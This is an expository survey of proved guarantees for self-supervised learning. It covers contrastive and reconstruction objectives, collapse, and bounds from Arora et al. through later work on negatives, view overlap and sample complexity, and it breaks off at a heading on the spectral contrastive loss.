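# Theoretical guarantees for self-supervised learning: what has been proved about contrastive and reconstruction objectives

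## Self-supervised objectives and what a downstream guarantee must show

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The training task is made from the data themselves, such as recognising that two altered copies come from the same photograph, or filling in a hidden part of a photograph. Engineers use these tasks to get a network that computes a useful vector of numbers for each input. A very simple classifier on top of these vectors can come close to the accuracy of a network trained on labels throughout. *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) compared the methods of the time on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The best of them reached about 75% accuracy this way, against 76.5% for the same kind of network trained on the labels. Since 2019, researchers have tried to prove when the simple classifier must succeed.

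Let $\bar x$ be an original input and $y(\bar x)$ its class, one of $C$. A random alteration, such as cropping, recolouring or masking, turns $\bar x$ into a view $x$. Two views $x$ and $x^+$ of the same input form a positive pair. A view $x^-$ of an independently drawn input is a negative, and may happen to have the same class as $x$. The encoder $f$ maps a view to its representation $f(x)$, a vector of dimension $d$. Many methods add a small network $g$, the projector, on top of $f$ and apply the training loss to the embedding $z=g(f(x))$, of dimension $d'$. After pretraining, they discard $g$ and keep $f$.

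The usual test of $f$ is the linear probe. The tester freezes $f$, fits a $d\times C$ matrix $W$ on labelled examples, and predicts the class $c$ for which the $c$-th entry of $W^\top f(x)$ is largest. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, define the linear-probe error of an encoder as the error of the best such matrix,

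$$\mathcal{E}(f)=\min_{W}\;\Pr_{\bar x}\big[\hat y_{f,W}(\bar x)\neq y(\bar x)\big],$$

where $\hat y_{f,W}(\bar x)$ is the most frequent prediction over the views of $\bar x$. The probe is weak on purpose. An encoder that copies its input loses no information, and a powerful classifier could still dig the class out of the copy; a linear one mostly cannot. A downstream guarantee is a theorem that bounds $\mathcal{E}(f)$ by quantities of the pretraining problem.

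### Four objectives

Training an encoder only to make the embeddings of positive pairs agree can fail, because an encoder that maps every input to the same vector achieves perfect agreement but is useless. This failure is called complete collapse, and the objectives below differ mostly in how they prevent it.

**InfoNCE** turns agreement into a multiple-choice question. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced it. With embeddings scaled to length one, $K$ negatives and a temperature $\tau>0$, a common form is

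$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{z^\top z^+/\tau}}{e^{z^\top z^+/\tau}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z^\top z_k^-/\tau}}\right].$$

The fraction is the probability that a softmax classifier assigns to the true partner among $K+1$ candidates. The loss falls as positive pairs become more similar relative to the negatives. A constant encoder gives every candidate the same probability, so its loss is $\log(K+1)$. With $K=3$ and $\tau=0.5$, that loss is 1.39, while an encoder with similarity 1 on positive pairs and 0 on negatives has a loss of 0.34.

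**VICReg** has no negatives. It works on a batch of $n$ inputs with embeddings $Z=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$ for one set of views and $Z^+$ for the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VICReg}}=\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i}\|z_i-z_i^+\|^2+\mu\,[v(Z)+v(Z^+)]+\nu\,[c(Z)+c(Z^+)].$$

The first term rewards agreement. The variance term $v$ averages $\max(0,\,1-\mathrm{std}_j)$ over the $d'$ coordinates, where $\mathrm{std}_j=\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z^j)+\epsilon}$ is the spread of coordinate $j$ across the batch. The covariance term $c$ is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of the batch covariance matrix, divided by $d'$. Bardes and his co-authors used $\lambda=\mu=25$, $\nu=1$ and $\epsilon=0.0001$. A constant encoder then has $v=0.99$ in each branch, which adds $25\times 1.98=49.5$ to the loss. Two identical coordinates with unit variance add nothing to $v$, but they increase $c$. The variance term uses the standard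 deviation because, with the plain variance in its place, the gradient vanishes near collapse and the embeddings still shrink to a point.

**BYOL** is a self-distillation method: one copy of the network learns to predict the output of another. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, train an online network with weights $\theta$, which carries an additional predictor $q$, against a target network with weights $\xi$:

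$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BYOL}}=\mathbb{E}\left\|\frac{q(z_\theta)}{\|q(z_\theta)\|}-\frac{z^+_\xi}{\|z^+_\xi\|}\right\|^2,\qquad \xi\leftarrow\beta\xi+(1-\beta)\theta.$$

The loss is low when $q$ can predict the target's embedding of one view from the online embedding of the other. Gradients update only $\theta$, and the target follows as a slow average, with $\beta$ starting at 0.996. The loss does not rule out collapse, since a constant output gives a loss of zero. Grill and colleagues report that their runs never collapsed, and they offer a hypothesis to explain this. If $q$ is always the best possible predictor, the gradient on $\theta$ reduces the variance that remains in the target embedding once the online embedding is known. A constant online embedding removes none of that variance, so training should move away from it. Their ablations fit this account. In the 300-epoch runs, the full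 method reached 72.5% accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy fell to 0.2% without the predictor and to 0.3% without the slow target, where chance is 0.1%. With no slow target, raising the predictor's learning rate, which keeps it close to optimal, brought accuracy back to 66.5%. This is good evidence for the predictor's role, but it is not a proof.

**The masked autoencoder** predicts the input itself. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, cut an image into patches, hide a random 75% of them, and give the encoder only the visible ones, which form the view $x$. A small decoder $h$ then fills in the set $H$ of hidden patches:

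$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{j\in H}\big\|h(f(x))_j-\bar x_j\big\|^2\right].$$

The loss is low when the decoder can recover missing pixels from the representation. Complete collapse gives a high loss, because the decoder can produce only one picture from a constant representation. The best such picture is the average image, and the loss is then the variance of the pixels. The risk is instead a representation full of pixel detail that a linear classifier cannot use. Kaiming He and colleagues found that increasing the decoder from one block to eight raised linear probe accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5%, while accuracy after fine-tuning (further training of the whole encoder on labels) barely moved, from 84.8% to 84.9%. They suggest that a deeper decoder handles more of the pixel-specific processing, so the encoder doesn't have to.

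All these figures date from 2020 and 2021, and the ranking they imply has not held up well. Bardes and colleagues listed SimCLR, the standard InfoNCE method for images, at 69.3%, four points behind VICReg. Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022) closed that gap by tuning SimCLR in *On the Duality Between Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*. They trace the closeness of the contrastive and non-contrastive families to an algebraic relation between contrasting samples and contrasting dimensions.

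### Dimensional collapse

An encoder can avoid complete collapse and still undergo dimensional collapse, in which its vectors vary along only a few directions. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs and computed the covariance matrix of its 128-dimensional embeddings. Several singular values, which measure the spread along each direction, had dropped to zero, even though SimCLR's loss uses negative pairs.

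They explain this in a linear network $z=Wx$ under InfoNCE. Gradient descent changes $W$ at the rate $W(\Sigma_0-\Sigma_1)$, where $\Sigma_0$ is a weighted covariance of the data and $\Sigma_1$ a weighted covariance of the alterations. Along a direction in which the alterations vary more than the data, the difference is negative and the weights decay to zero. With two linear layers, directions can vanish even under mild alterations, because each singular value grows in proportion to its own size and the small ones grow more slowly. The projector protects the representation from much of this collapse. When Jing and colleagues trained without a projector, the collapse appeared in the representation. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) cites work in which the rank of the representations, a count of the directions in use, was a good proxy for downstream accuracy.

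### Alignment and uniformity

Two pressures act in a contrastive loss. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, separated and measured them. Alignment is the closeness of positive pairs, and uniformity is the even spread of all embeddings over the unit sphere:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\mathbb{E}\,\|z-z^+\|^{\alpha},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}=\log\,\mathbb{E}\;e^{-t\|z-z^-\|^2},$$

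with $\alpha,t>0$ and lower values better in both. Take $t=2$ and embeddings on a circle. If all of them sit at one point, the uniformity loss is 0. Two opposite points in equal shares give $-0.69$, and four evenly spaced points give $-1.35$.

Wang and Isola proved that, as the number of negatives grows,

$$\lim_{K\to\infty}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}}-\log K\big)=-\frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}\,[z^\top z^+]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\log\mathbb{E}_{x^-}\,e^{z^\top z^-/\tau}.$$

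An encoder minimises the first term exactly when it is perfectly aligned. A perfectly uniform encoder, if one exists, minimises the second. The distance from the limit shrinks like $K^{-1/2}$. In the proof, the average over many negatives converges to its expected value, which leaves one term for the positive pair and one for the negatives. On a finite set of images, no encoder can be both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform, because perfect alignment leaves at most one distinct point per image.

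Their experiments support the two measures as descriptions of good encoders. Among 306 encoders trained on the STL-10 image set, those with low values of both had the most accurate linear probes. Training on the two terms alone gave 81.15% accuracy, against 80.46% for the best purely contrastive encoder. When alignment was weighted far too heavily, the encoder mapped every input to the same vector. On sentence data, training on the two terms alone did worse than the contrastive loss, at 73.8% against 77.5% on film reviews, so the two terms do not capture every effect of training with finite $K$.

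### Why a low loss proves nothing about labels

None of the objectives above uses labels, so two encoders can have the same loss but very different downstream accuracy. Suppose there are four inputs, two cats and two dogs, whose views never coincide. One encoder sends all views of each input to a single point on the circle, with the cats at 0° and 90° and the dogs at 180° and 270°. A line through the centre separates the classes, so the probe is perfect. A second encoder swaps the points of the second cat and the first dog. Positive pairs still agree exactly and the four points are the same, so InfoNCE has exactly the same value. But the cats are now at 0° and 180°, and the dogs at 90° and 270°. Any line through the centre puts opposite points on opposite sides, so the probe gets one cat and one dog wrong, and its accuracy is 50%.

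The exchange also works on a large scale. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, proved that when views of different inputs never overlap and $d$ is small compared with the number of inputs, a shuffle of this kind can bring any encoder close to chance on two balanced classes without raising its contrastive loss. Any bound that depends only on the data, the views, the labels, the loss value and $d$ is then vacuous, because it permits an error as large as that of guessing. A guarantee therefore needs something more than the loss. The argument from pretraining to labels has five links.

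### The five links of a guarantee

**Assumptions linking views to labels.** Knowledge of the task can enter only through the alterations. A view must still reveal its class, so HaoChen and colleagues require that some classifier recover the label from a view with error probability at most $\alpha$ (unrelated to the exponent in the alignment loss). A recoloured photograph meets this condition if the classes are dog breeds, but not if they are car colours. This condition alone does not rule out the four-input example, so the views must also connect different inputs of the same class. The earliest theorems assume conditional independence, under which two views share no information beyond the class. Later theorems assume that views of similar inputs overlap, so that chains of shared views connect the inputs of a class.

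**The population minimiser.** The population loss is the expected loss over the data distribution, and its minimiser is the encoder that unlimited data and perfect optimisation would give. For InfoNCE, by Bayes' rule, the best prediction of which candidate is the true partner of $x$ weights each candidate $x'$ by the ratio $\Pr(x,x')/(\Pr(x)\Pr(x'))$. This ratio measures how much more often $x$ and $x'$ form a positive pair than they would by chance. If the encoder is flexible enough, the minimiser therefore makes $e^{z^\top z'/\tau}$ proportional to this ratio.

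Finding the vectors behind such a table of ratios is a problem of eigenvectors and low-rank approximation. An eigenvector of a matrix $A$ is a vector $v$ that $A$ only stretches, $Av=\gamma v$, and the factor $\gamma$ is its eigenvalue. Suppose there are just two views, $u$ and $w$, each with probability 0.5, and a positive pair is $(u,u)$ or $(w,w)$ with probability 0.4 each and $(u,w)$ or $(w,u)$ with probability 0.1 each. Dividing each entry by $\sqrt{\Pr(x)\Pr(x')}=0.5$ gives

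$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad v_1=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\ \gamma_1=1,\qquad v_2=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\ \gamma_2=0.6.$$

The eigenvalues measure how stable features are across views. If a feature equals $1$ on $u$ and $-1$ on $w$, its expected value on the other view, starting from $u$, is $0.8-0.2=0.6=\gamma_2$. A low-rank approximation replaces $A$ with a matrix built from fewer vectors. Since $A$ has no negative eigenvalues, the Eckart–Young theorem implies that the best approximation keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Keeping only $v_1$ gives a matrix with 0.5 everywhere, and the squared error is $4\times0.3^2=0.36=\gamma_2^2$. HaoChen and colleagues designed a variant of InfoNCE, the spectral contrastive loss, whose population minimiser is this truncation to $d$ eigenvectors. Here, $d=1$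 represents both views as 1, which is useless, while $d=2$ represents $u$ as $(1,\,0.77)$ and $w$ as $(1,\,-0.77)$.

**Why a linear probe can recover the labels.** If $u$ and $w$ belong to different classes, the probe can separate them by the sign of the second coordinate. *Understanding Deep Learning with Unlabeled Data* (Haochen) illustrates the general case with three groups of views that never mix. The top three eigenvectors then mark which group a view belongs to, and a linear classifier can pick out any group or any union of groups. A loss fixes the eigenvectors only up to rotation, but this doesn't affect the best probe's predictions, because they stay the same when all representations are multiplied by one invertible matrix, or each by its own positive number. The argument requires $d$ to be at least the number of groups. In the four-input example, each input is its own group, so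 the probe would have succeeded with four dimensions. For a real collection of images without overlap, this would take one dimension per image.

Training minimises the empirical loss, an average over the training examples. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) compares the empirical and population versions of InfoNCE, which differ only in whether the expectation is over the sample or the data distribution. A complete guarantee must bound the gap between these two losses and the additional error from fitting the probe on $m$ labelled examples per class. In HaoChen and colleagues' theorem, the number of unlabelled examples required is polynomial in the Rademacher complexity of the network class, which measures how well its members can fit random noise. The number of labelled examples required grows only linearly in $d$. HaoChen argues that the gap between the empirical and population losses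 is no longer the main difficulty because unlabelled data is so plentiful.

**Whether training finds the minimiser.** Most theorems assume that the network can represent a minimiser of the loss and that training finds one. For BYOL there may be no such minimiser, since Grill and colleagues conjecture that its updates don't follow the gradient of any single loss over both sets of weights. Contrastive losses often have too many minimisers. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) studies data generated from hidden factors that lie uniformly on a sphere. If the views vary all the factors, according to a particular bell-shaped distribution, every minimiser in the limit of many negatives recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection. If the views leave some factors fixed, a distorted map can have a strictly lower loss than any faithful one. A corrected loss makes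 the faithful maps minimisers again, but they are not the only ones. Which solution training finds then depends on the inductive bias, the preference of the architecture and training algorithm for some solutions over others. This bias can help. In *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, HaoChen and Ma (2022) proved that an encoder of limited capacity recovers the groupings that suit its architecture and ignores many others, so $d$ can be far smaller than the number of groups in the data.

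## The first contrastive guarantee: views that are independent given the class

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, proved the first theorem that bounds downstream error by a contrastive loss. The theorem assumes that the views are independent given the class, which makes the proof a few lines long. Much later work follows the same outline but tightens the bound or weakens the assumption.

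### The bound for one negative

Arora and colleagues suppose that the unlabelled data come from $C$ latent classes, categories such as "dog" that the training algorithm never sees. Class $c$ occurs with probability $\rho(c)$, and its members follow a distribution $\mathcal D_c$. A positive pair consists of two independent draws, $x$ and $x^+$, from $\mathcal D_{c^+}$, where the class $c^+$ is drawn from $\rho$. The pair could be two different photographs of dogs, for example. A negative $x^-$ is a draw from $\mathcal D_{c^-}$, where the class $c^-$ is also drawn from $\rho$. The downstream task uses the same classes.

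The theorem concerns one particular linear classifier, the mean classifier. Its weight for class $c$ is the average representation $\mu_c=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D_c}f(x)$, and it predicts the class with the largest $\mu_c^\top f(x)$. The best linear probe has a loss at least as low. On a task with two classes $c$ and $c'$, an input $x$ of class $c$ has the margin $f(x)^\top(\mu_c-\mu_{c'})$, which is negative when the classifier errs. The supervised loss $\mathcal L_{\text{sup}}(f)$ is the average of $\ell(\text{margin})$ over pairs of distinct classes and their members. Here $\ell$ is either the hinge loss $\max(0,1-v)$ or the logistic loss $\log_2(1+e^{-v})$. Both are convex and both equal 1 at zero margin. The contrastive loss with one negative uses the same $\ell$:

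$$\mathcal L_{\text{con}}(f)=\mathbb E\;\ell\big(f(x)^\top(f(x^+)-f(x^-))\big).$$

With the logistic $\ell$ this is InfoNCE with $K=1$ and temperature 1, measured in bits and applied directly to the representation.

A class collision occurs when the negative belongs to the same class as $x$, the anchor. Its probability is $\kappa=\sum_c\rho(c)^2$, or $1/C$ when the classes are balanced. The theorem states that every encoder satisfies

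$$\mathcal L_{\text{sup}}(f)\le\frac{\mathcal L_{\text{con}}(f)-\kappa}{1-\kappa}.$$

For the proof, fix the anchor and the two classes, and average over $x^+$ and $x^-$ only. Because $\ell$ is convex, Jensen's inequality says that the average of $\ell$ is at least $\ell$ of the average. The average of $f(x^+)$ is $\mu_{c^+}$ and the average of $f(x^-)$ is $\mu_{c^-}$, so

$$\mathcal L_{\text{con}}(f)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{c^+,c^-,x}\;\ell\big(f(x)^\top(\mu_{c^+}-\mu_{c^-})\big)=\kappa\cdot 1+(1-\kappa)\,\mathcal L_{\text{sup}}(f).$$

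The equality splits the expectation into two cases. With probability $\kappa$ the classes coincide, the two means cancel, and the loss is $\ell(0)=1$. Otherwise the classes differ and the expression is the supervised loss of the mean classifier. Rearranging gives the theorem.

With ten balanced classes, $\kappa=0.1$. A contrastive loss of 0.3 then gives $\mathcal L_{\text{sup}}\le(0.3-0.1)/0.9\approx0.22$. Since $\ell$ is at least 1 whenever the classifier errs, the mean classifier picks the wrong one of two classes at most 22% of the time, averaged over the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. In the ten-way task, an input is misclassified only if at least one of the nine other classes scores higher than the true class. The union bound on the error is therefore $9\times0.22\approx2$, which is vacuous. For this bound to beat guessing on ten classes, the contrastive loss would have to be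 below 0.19. It can never be below 0.1, because collisions alone contribute that much.

The proof uses conditional independence at the Jensen step. With $x$ fixed, the average of $f(x^+)$ is the class mean only because $x^+$ is drawn independently from the class. If $x^+$ is instead another crop of the same photograph, the average is taken over that photograph's crops, and the right-hand side no longer describes a classifier over classes.

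The Jensen step is also looser when the representations within a class are scattered. Arora and colleagues measure this scatter with the intraclass deviation $s(f)$, which for each class multiplies the spread of $f(x)$ along its widest direction by the average length of $f(x)$. A collision has a loss of 1 if all members of the class have the same representation, and up to a multiple of $s(f)$ more if they don't. An encoder can therefore separate the classes well and still have a high contrastive loss. One remedy, which follows from the proof, is to use the average of $b$ positives and the average of $b$ negatives in the loss. This tightens the inequality because both averages lie closer to the class means. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, raising $b$ from 2 to 10 increased two-way accuracy from 88.1% to 89.7%.

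In the main experiments, Arora and colleagues used the true labels to draw positive pairs from the same class, as their theory assumes. On two-way tasks from CIFAR-100, the mean classifier reached 92.0% accuracy on the contrastive representations and 95.9% on representations from supervised training. The difference was much larger on the full 100-way task, which the theorem does not cover. There, a trained linear classifier reached 36.9% on the contrastive representations, while the mean classifier alone reached 69.9% on the supervised ones.

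### Why more negatives seemed harmful

With $K$ negatives and balanced classes, at least one negative shares the anchor's class with probability $\kappa_K=1-(1-1/C)^K$. In the general theorem of Arora and colleagues, the weight on $s(f)$ is proportional to $K\kappa/(1-\kappa_K)$, which grows exponentially in $K$. They also construct a case in which extra negatives lead training to a worse encoder. Each class has two inputs, and training chooses between two encoders using the hinge loss on the hardest negative. One encoder sends the two inputs of class $i$ to $3e_i$ and $e_i$, where $e_i$ is the $i$-th coordinate direction, so a linear probe is perfect. The other sends every input to zero and has a loss of 1. The good encoder has zero loss when all negatives come from other classes. When a negative shares the anchor's class, however, it can land at $3e_i$ while the positive is at $e_i$, and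 the loss is then 3 or 7. With ten balanced classes, the good encoder's average loss is 0.18 at $K=1$, 0.90 at $K=6$ and 1.02 at $K=7$, so training selects the zero encoder when there are seven or more negatives.

The example depends on having so few encoders to choose from. An encoder that sent both inputs of class $i$ to $3e_i$ would have a loss of exactly 1 on a collision and 0 otherwise, and it would have the lowest loss at every $K$.

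*Understanding Negative Samples in Instance Discriminative Self-supervised Representation Learning* (Nozawa and Sato, 2021), however, reports that accuracy improved with larger $K$. With SimCLR trained on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset using real augmentations, linear-probe accuracy rose from 82.0% at $K=31$ to 87.7% at $K=511$. Yet at $K=32$ about 97% of the training tuples contain a collision, and according to the earlier analysis only the remaining 3% carry information about the supervised loss.

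Nozawa and Sato replaced the probability of avoiding collisions with the probability of covering all the classes. A ten-way supervised loss compares an input with all ten class means, so a training tuple resembles the supervised task when its $K+1$ classes include all ten. This is the coupon collector's problem, and for $K=32$ the probability $v_{K+1}$ of full coverage is 0.72. Their bound multiplies the contrastive loss by $2/v_{K+1}$, which approaches 2 as $K$ grows. The bound is infinite when $K+1$ is smaller than the number of classes $C$, although contrastive training works there too. *Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) combined collisions and coverage into a trade-off and gave an example with two encoders. One confuses each class with a partner class, and the other separates all classes but adds some noise. With few negatives, the partner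 class seldom appears among them, so the confusing encoder has the lower contrastive loss. Once $K$ exceeds about 5% of $C$, the better encoder has the lower loss. With far more negatives, collisions make its noise raise the loss so much that the confusing encoder again has the lower loss.

### Two-sided bounds

The conflict disappears when the supervised loss is the ordinary cross-entropy over all $C$ classes. The denominator of that loss contains a term for the input's own class. Negatives from the anchor's class estimate this term, so a collision rate of $1/C$ is exactly right. Two-sided bounds make this precise. For balanced classes and representations of length one, write

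$$\mathcal L_{\text{mean}}(f)=-\mathbb E\,[f(x)^\top\mu_y]+\mathbb E\log\sum_{c=1}^{C}e^{f(x)^\top\mu_c},$$

$$\tilde{\mathcal L}_{\text{con}}(f)=-\mathbb E\,[f(x)^\top f(x^+)]+\mathbb E\log\frac CK\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f(x)^\top f(x_k^-)}.$$

The first is the cross-entropy of the mean classifier, and the second is a contrastive loss shifted by the constant $\log(C/K)$, which does not affect training. Under conditional independence, the two losses have the same first term. They differ in the second term, where the cross-entropy sums over the classes and the contrastive loss samples them.

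Bao, Nagano and Nozawa (2021), in *On the Surrogate Gap between Contrastive and Supervised Losses*, proved that the supervised loss exceeds the shifted contrastive loss by at most $2\log\cosh(1)\approx0.87$, and falls below it by at most the same amount plus a term that vanishes as $K$ grows. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, the journal version of work from 2022, sharpened this to

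$$\tilde{\mathcal L}_{\text{con}}(f)-\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\,|\,y)-\frac{e}{\sqrt K}\;\le\;\mathcal L_{\text{mean}}(f)\;\le\;\tilde{\mathcal L}_{\text{con}}(f)+\frac{e}{\sqrt K},$$

where $e\approx2.718$ and the variance is the average squared distance of $f(x)$ from its class mean. For the upper bound, Jensen's inequality replaces each negative by its class mean, as before. What remains is an average over $K$ randomly drawn classes, and its error as an estimate of the average over all $C$ classes shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$.

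The table compares the upper bounds for ten balanced classes, in the forms given by Bao et al. and Zhang et al. The first three bounds also subtract an average collision term before multiplying.

| Upper bound | $K=9$ | $K=32$ | $K=511$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | loss × 7,100 | loss × 41 | loss × 2·10²³ |
| Nozawa and Sato | loss × 5,500 | loss × 2.8 | loss × 2.0 |
| *Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning* | loss × 31 | loss × 116 | loss × 5·10²³ |
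| Bao and colleagues | loss + 0.87 | loss + 0.87 | loss + 0.87 |
| Zhang and colleagues | loss + 0.91 | loss + 0.48 | loss + 0.12 |

The bounds in the last two rows are also weaker than they look. With ten classes and unit-length representations, the best possible encoder maps each class to one point and spreads the ten points as evenly as possible. Its cross-entropy under the mean classifier is 1.38, while uniform guessing gives $\log 10=2.30$. For this encoder, the bound of Bao and colleagues is 2.25 at large $K$, barely below guessing, and that of Zhang and colleagues is about 1.50 at $K=511$. Neither bound implies anything about accuracy. Each misclassified input has a loss of at least $\log 2=0.69$, so the error rate is at most the loss divided by 0.69. Dividing either bound by 0.69 gives more than 2, and an error rate can never exceed 1. A lower temperature would reduce the ideal loss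 but raise the constant, from 0.87 to 2.65 at $\tau=0.5$.

When Bao and colleagues drew positive pairs from the true classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy fell as $K$ rose, though the supervised loss did not get significantly worse. On Wiki-3029, a set of sentences in which each of 3,029 Wikipedia articles is a class, accuracy rose with $K$ or levelled off. In *Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt in Contrastive Learning?*, Awasthi, Dikkala and Kamath (2022) proved that, in the latent-class model, the downstream performance of the representation that minimises the population contrastive loss does not degrade as $K$ grows. Any harm must then come from a restricted set of encoders, finite data or imperfect training.

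### From independence to overlapping views

All the bounds so far assume that a positive pair shares only its class. Two crops of one photograph also share the lighting, the background and the particular dog. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace independence with a weaker condition, that the two views of a pair have different labels with probability at most $\alpha$. The upper bound becomes

$$\mathcal L_{\text{mean}}(f)\le\tilde{\mathcal L}_{\text{con}}(f)+2\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\,|\,y)}+4\sqrt\alpha+\frac{e}{\sqrt K}.$$

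The new variance term can be as large as 2, which is more than the difference in loss between a perfect encoder and guessing. It equals 2 for the second encoder in the earlier example with two cats and two dogs.

Overlap between views controls this term. Connect two training inputs if some alteration of one gives exactly the same view as some alteration of the other, as when crops of two cars both show a tyre. Suppose that these links join all the inputs of each class, directly or through intermediaries, and that the encoder places the two views of any positive pair within distance $\varepsilon$ of each other. Two linked inputs then have nearby representations, because both lie close to that of the shared view. By the triangle inequality, the distance between any two members of a class is at most a multiple of $\varepsilon$ times the number of links between them. If $D$ is the largest radius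 of any class's network, the variance term gives way to $2D\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{mean}}(f)\le\tilde{\mathcal L}_{\text{con}}(f)+2D\varepsilon+4\sqrt\alpha+\frac{e}{\sqrt K}.$$

The contrastive loss can now group a class together without directly comparing two photographs of it. The requirements on the constants are still strict. With $D=4$, $\varepsilon=0.05$, $\alpha=0.01$ and $K=511$, the added terms are $0.4+0.4+0.12=0.92$, which equals the entire distance from 1.38 to 2.30 in the ten-class example. The bound $\varepsilon$ must also hold for every positive pair, but training controls only the average.

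The theory predicts that augmentation of intermediate strength works best, because weak augmentation leaves inputs isolated and very strong augmentation links inputs of different classes. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by varying the size of random crops. With crops covering at least 99% of the image, most images were isolated and linear-probe accuracy was 25%. With crops covering 8% to 100%, accuracy was 75% and 96.4% of the links joined images of the same class. With crops covering 1% to 3%, accuracy was 29% and 87.6% of the links joined images of different classes. Checking every possible crop for an exact match is infeasible, so they linked two images when a pretrained network represented some of their views as similar. The experiment therefore supports the prediction about augmentation strength but does not show that the assumption of exact overlap holds.

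Huang, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Generalization of Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, allow approximate overlap and bound the error rate itself. They require that a fraction $\sigma$ of each class lie in a main part, in which any two inputs have some pair of views within distance $\delta$. No two classes may share a view. Let $R_\varepsilon$ be the probability that an input has two views whose representations differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If the class centres are far enough apart, the classifier that picks the nearest centre has an error of at most $(1-\sigma)+R_\varepsilon$. For $\sigma=0.9$ and $R_\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 11%, but the condition on the centres is strict. With ten balanced classes, even if $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are zero, the cosine between any two centres must be below about $-0.075$, and ten directions can't all have pairwise cosines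 below $-0.11$. At $\sigma=0.99$ and $R_\varepsilon=0.001$, a cosine of 0.7 is enough.

### How much unlabelled data

The theorems above concern the population loss, while training minimises an average over $n$ tuples of an anchor, a positive and $K$ negatives. Arora and colleagues bound the resulting generalisation error by a quantity proportional to $K\sqrt{d/n}$, which is informative only if $n\ge K^2d$. *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out that for a well-known image model that used 65,536 negatives, with $d=128$, this requires about $5\cdot10^{11}$ tuples.

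Lei and colleagues reduced the dependence on $K$ in two steps. The loss is a function of $K$ numbers, the differences in similarity between the positive and each negative. They first measured changes in this list by their Euclidean length, which gives a bound that grows like $\sqrt K$. But the logistic loss is less sensitive than that. If every difference moves by 0.1, the loss moves by at most 0.1, whatever $K$ is, whereas the Euclidean length of the change at $K=65{,}536$ is 25.6. They then measured a change by its largest entry instead, treating the $n$ tuples as $nK$ separate triples and controlling all the similarity differences at once, which adds only a logarithmic factor. The error becomes $\sqrt{d/n}$ up to logarithms.

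If some encoder has a contrastive loss close to zero, the rate improves further, to $d/n$. For $d=128$ and a million tuples, the rate is then 0.0001 instead of 0.011, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the latent-class model, collisions keep the loss away from zero unless there are many more classes than negatives, so the faster rate rarely applies there.

The logarithmic bound still gets slightly worse with every added negative. *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) obtains a bound that improves with $K$ by defining the population loss as a comparison of each anchor with the whole distribution of negatives, which the $K$ negatives in training approximate. Sampling the $n$ anchors then contributes $1/\sqrt n$ to the generalisation error. Sampling the negatives contributes $1/\sqrt K$ in the self-supervised setting,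 where all anchors share the same $K$ negatives, and $1/K$ in a supervised setting, where each anchor has its own negatives and labels ensure that they are irrelevant to it. With a million anchors and 1,000 negatives, and ignoring constants, the self-supervised contributions are 0.001 from anchors and 0.03 from negatives, so adding negatives would help much more than adding anchors.

Li and colleagues also address a question that the earlier bounds leave open. A small gap between two losses does not show that the encoder with the lowest contrastive loss is also the best one downstream. They prove such a result, called statistical consistency, for retrieval. Given a query $x$, let $\mathcal E(s)$ be the probability that the scoring function $s$, for instance $f(x)^\top f(x')$, ranks a relevant item above an irrelevant one, with ties counting half. If $\mathcal L(s)$ is the population contrastive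 loss, and stars mark the best values over all scoring functions, then

$$\mathcal E^*-\mathcal E(s)\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\mathcal L(s)-\mathcal L^*}.$$

Cutting the excess contrastive loss by a factor of 100 therefore cuts the bound on the retrieval shortfall by a factor of 10, and at zero excess the ranking is optimal. This result doesn't require conditional independence. In the self-supervised setting, however, the relevant item is the other view of the same input, so the guarantee doesn't involve class labels. In the earlier example with two cats and two dogs, both encoders have a retrieval score of 0.875, the highest possible when one negative in four is a view of the query's own input, but a linear probe on one of them reaches only 50% accuracy.

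## The spectral contrastive loss: a guarantee from overlapping views

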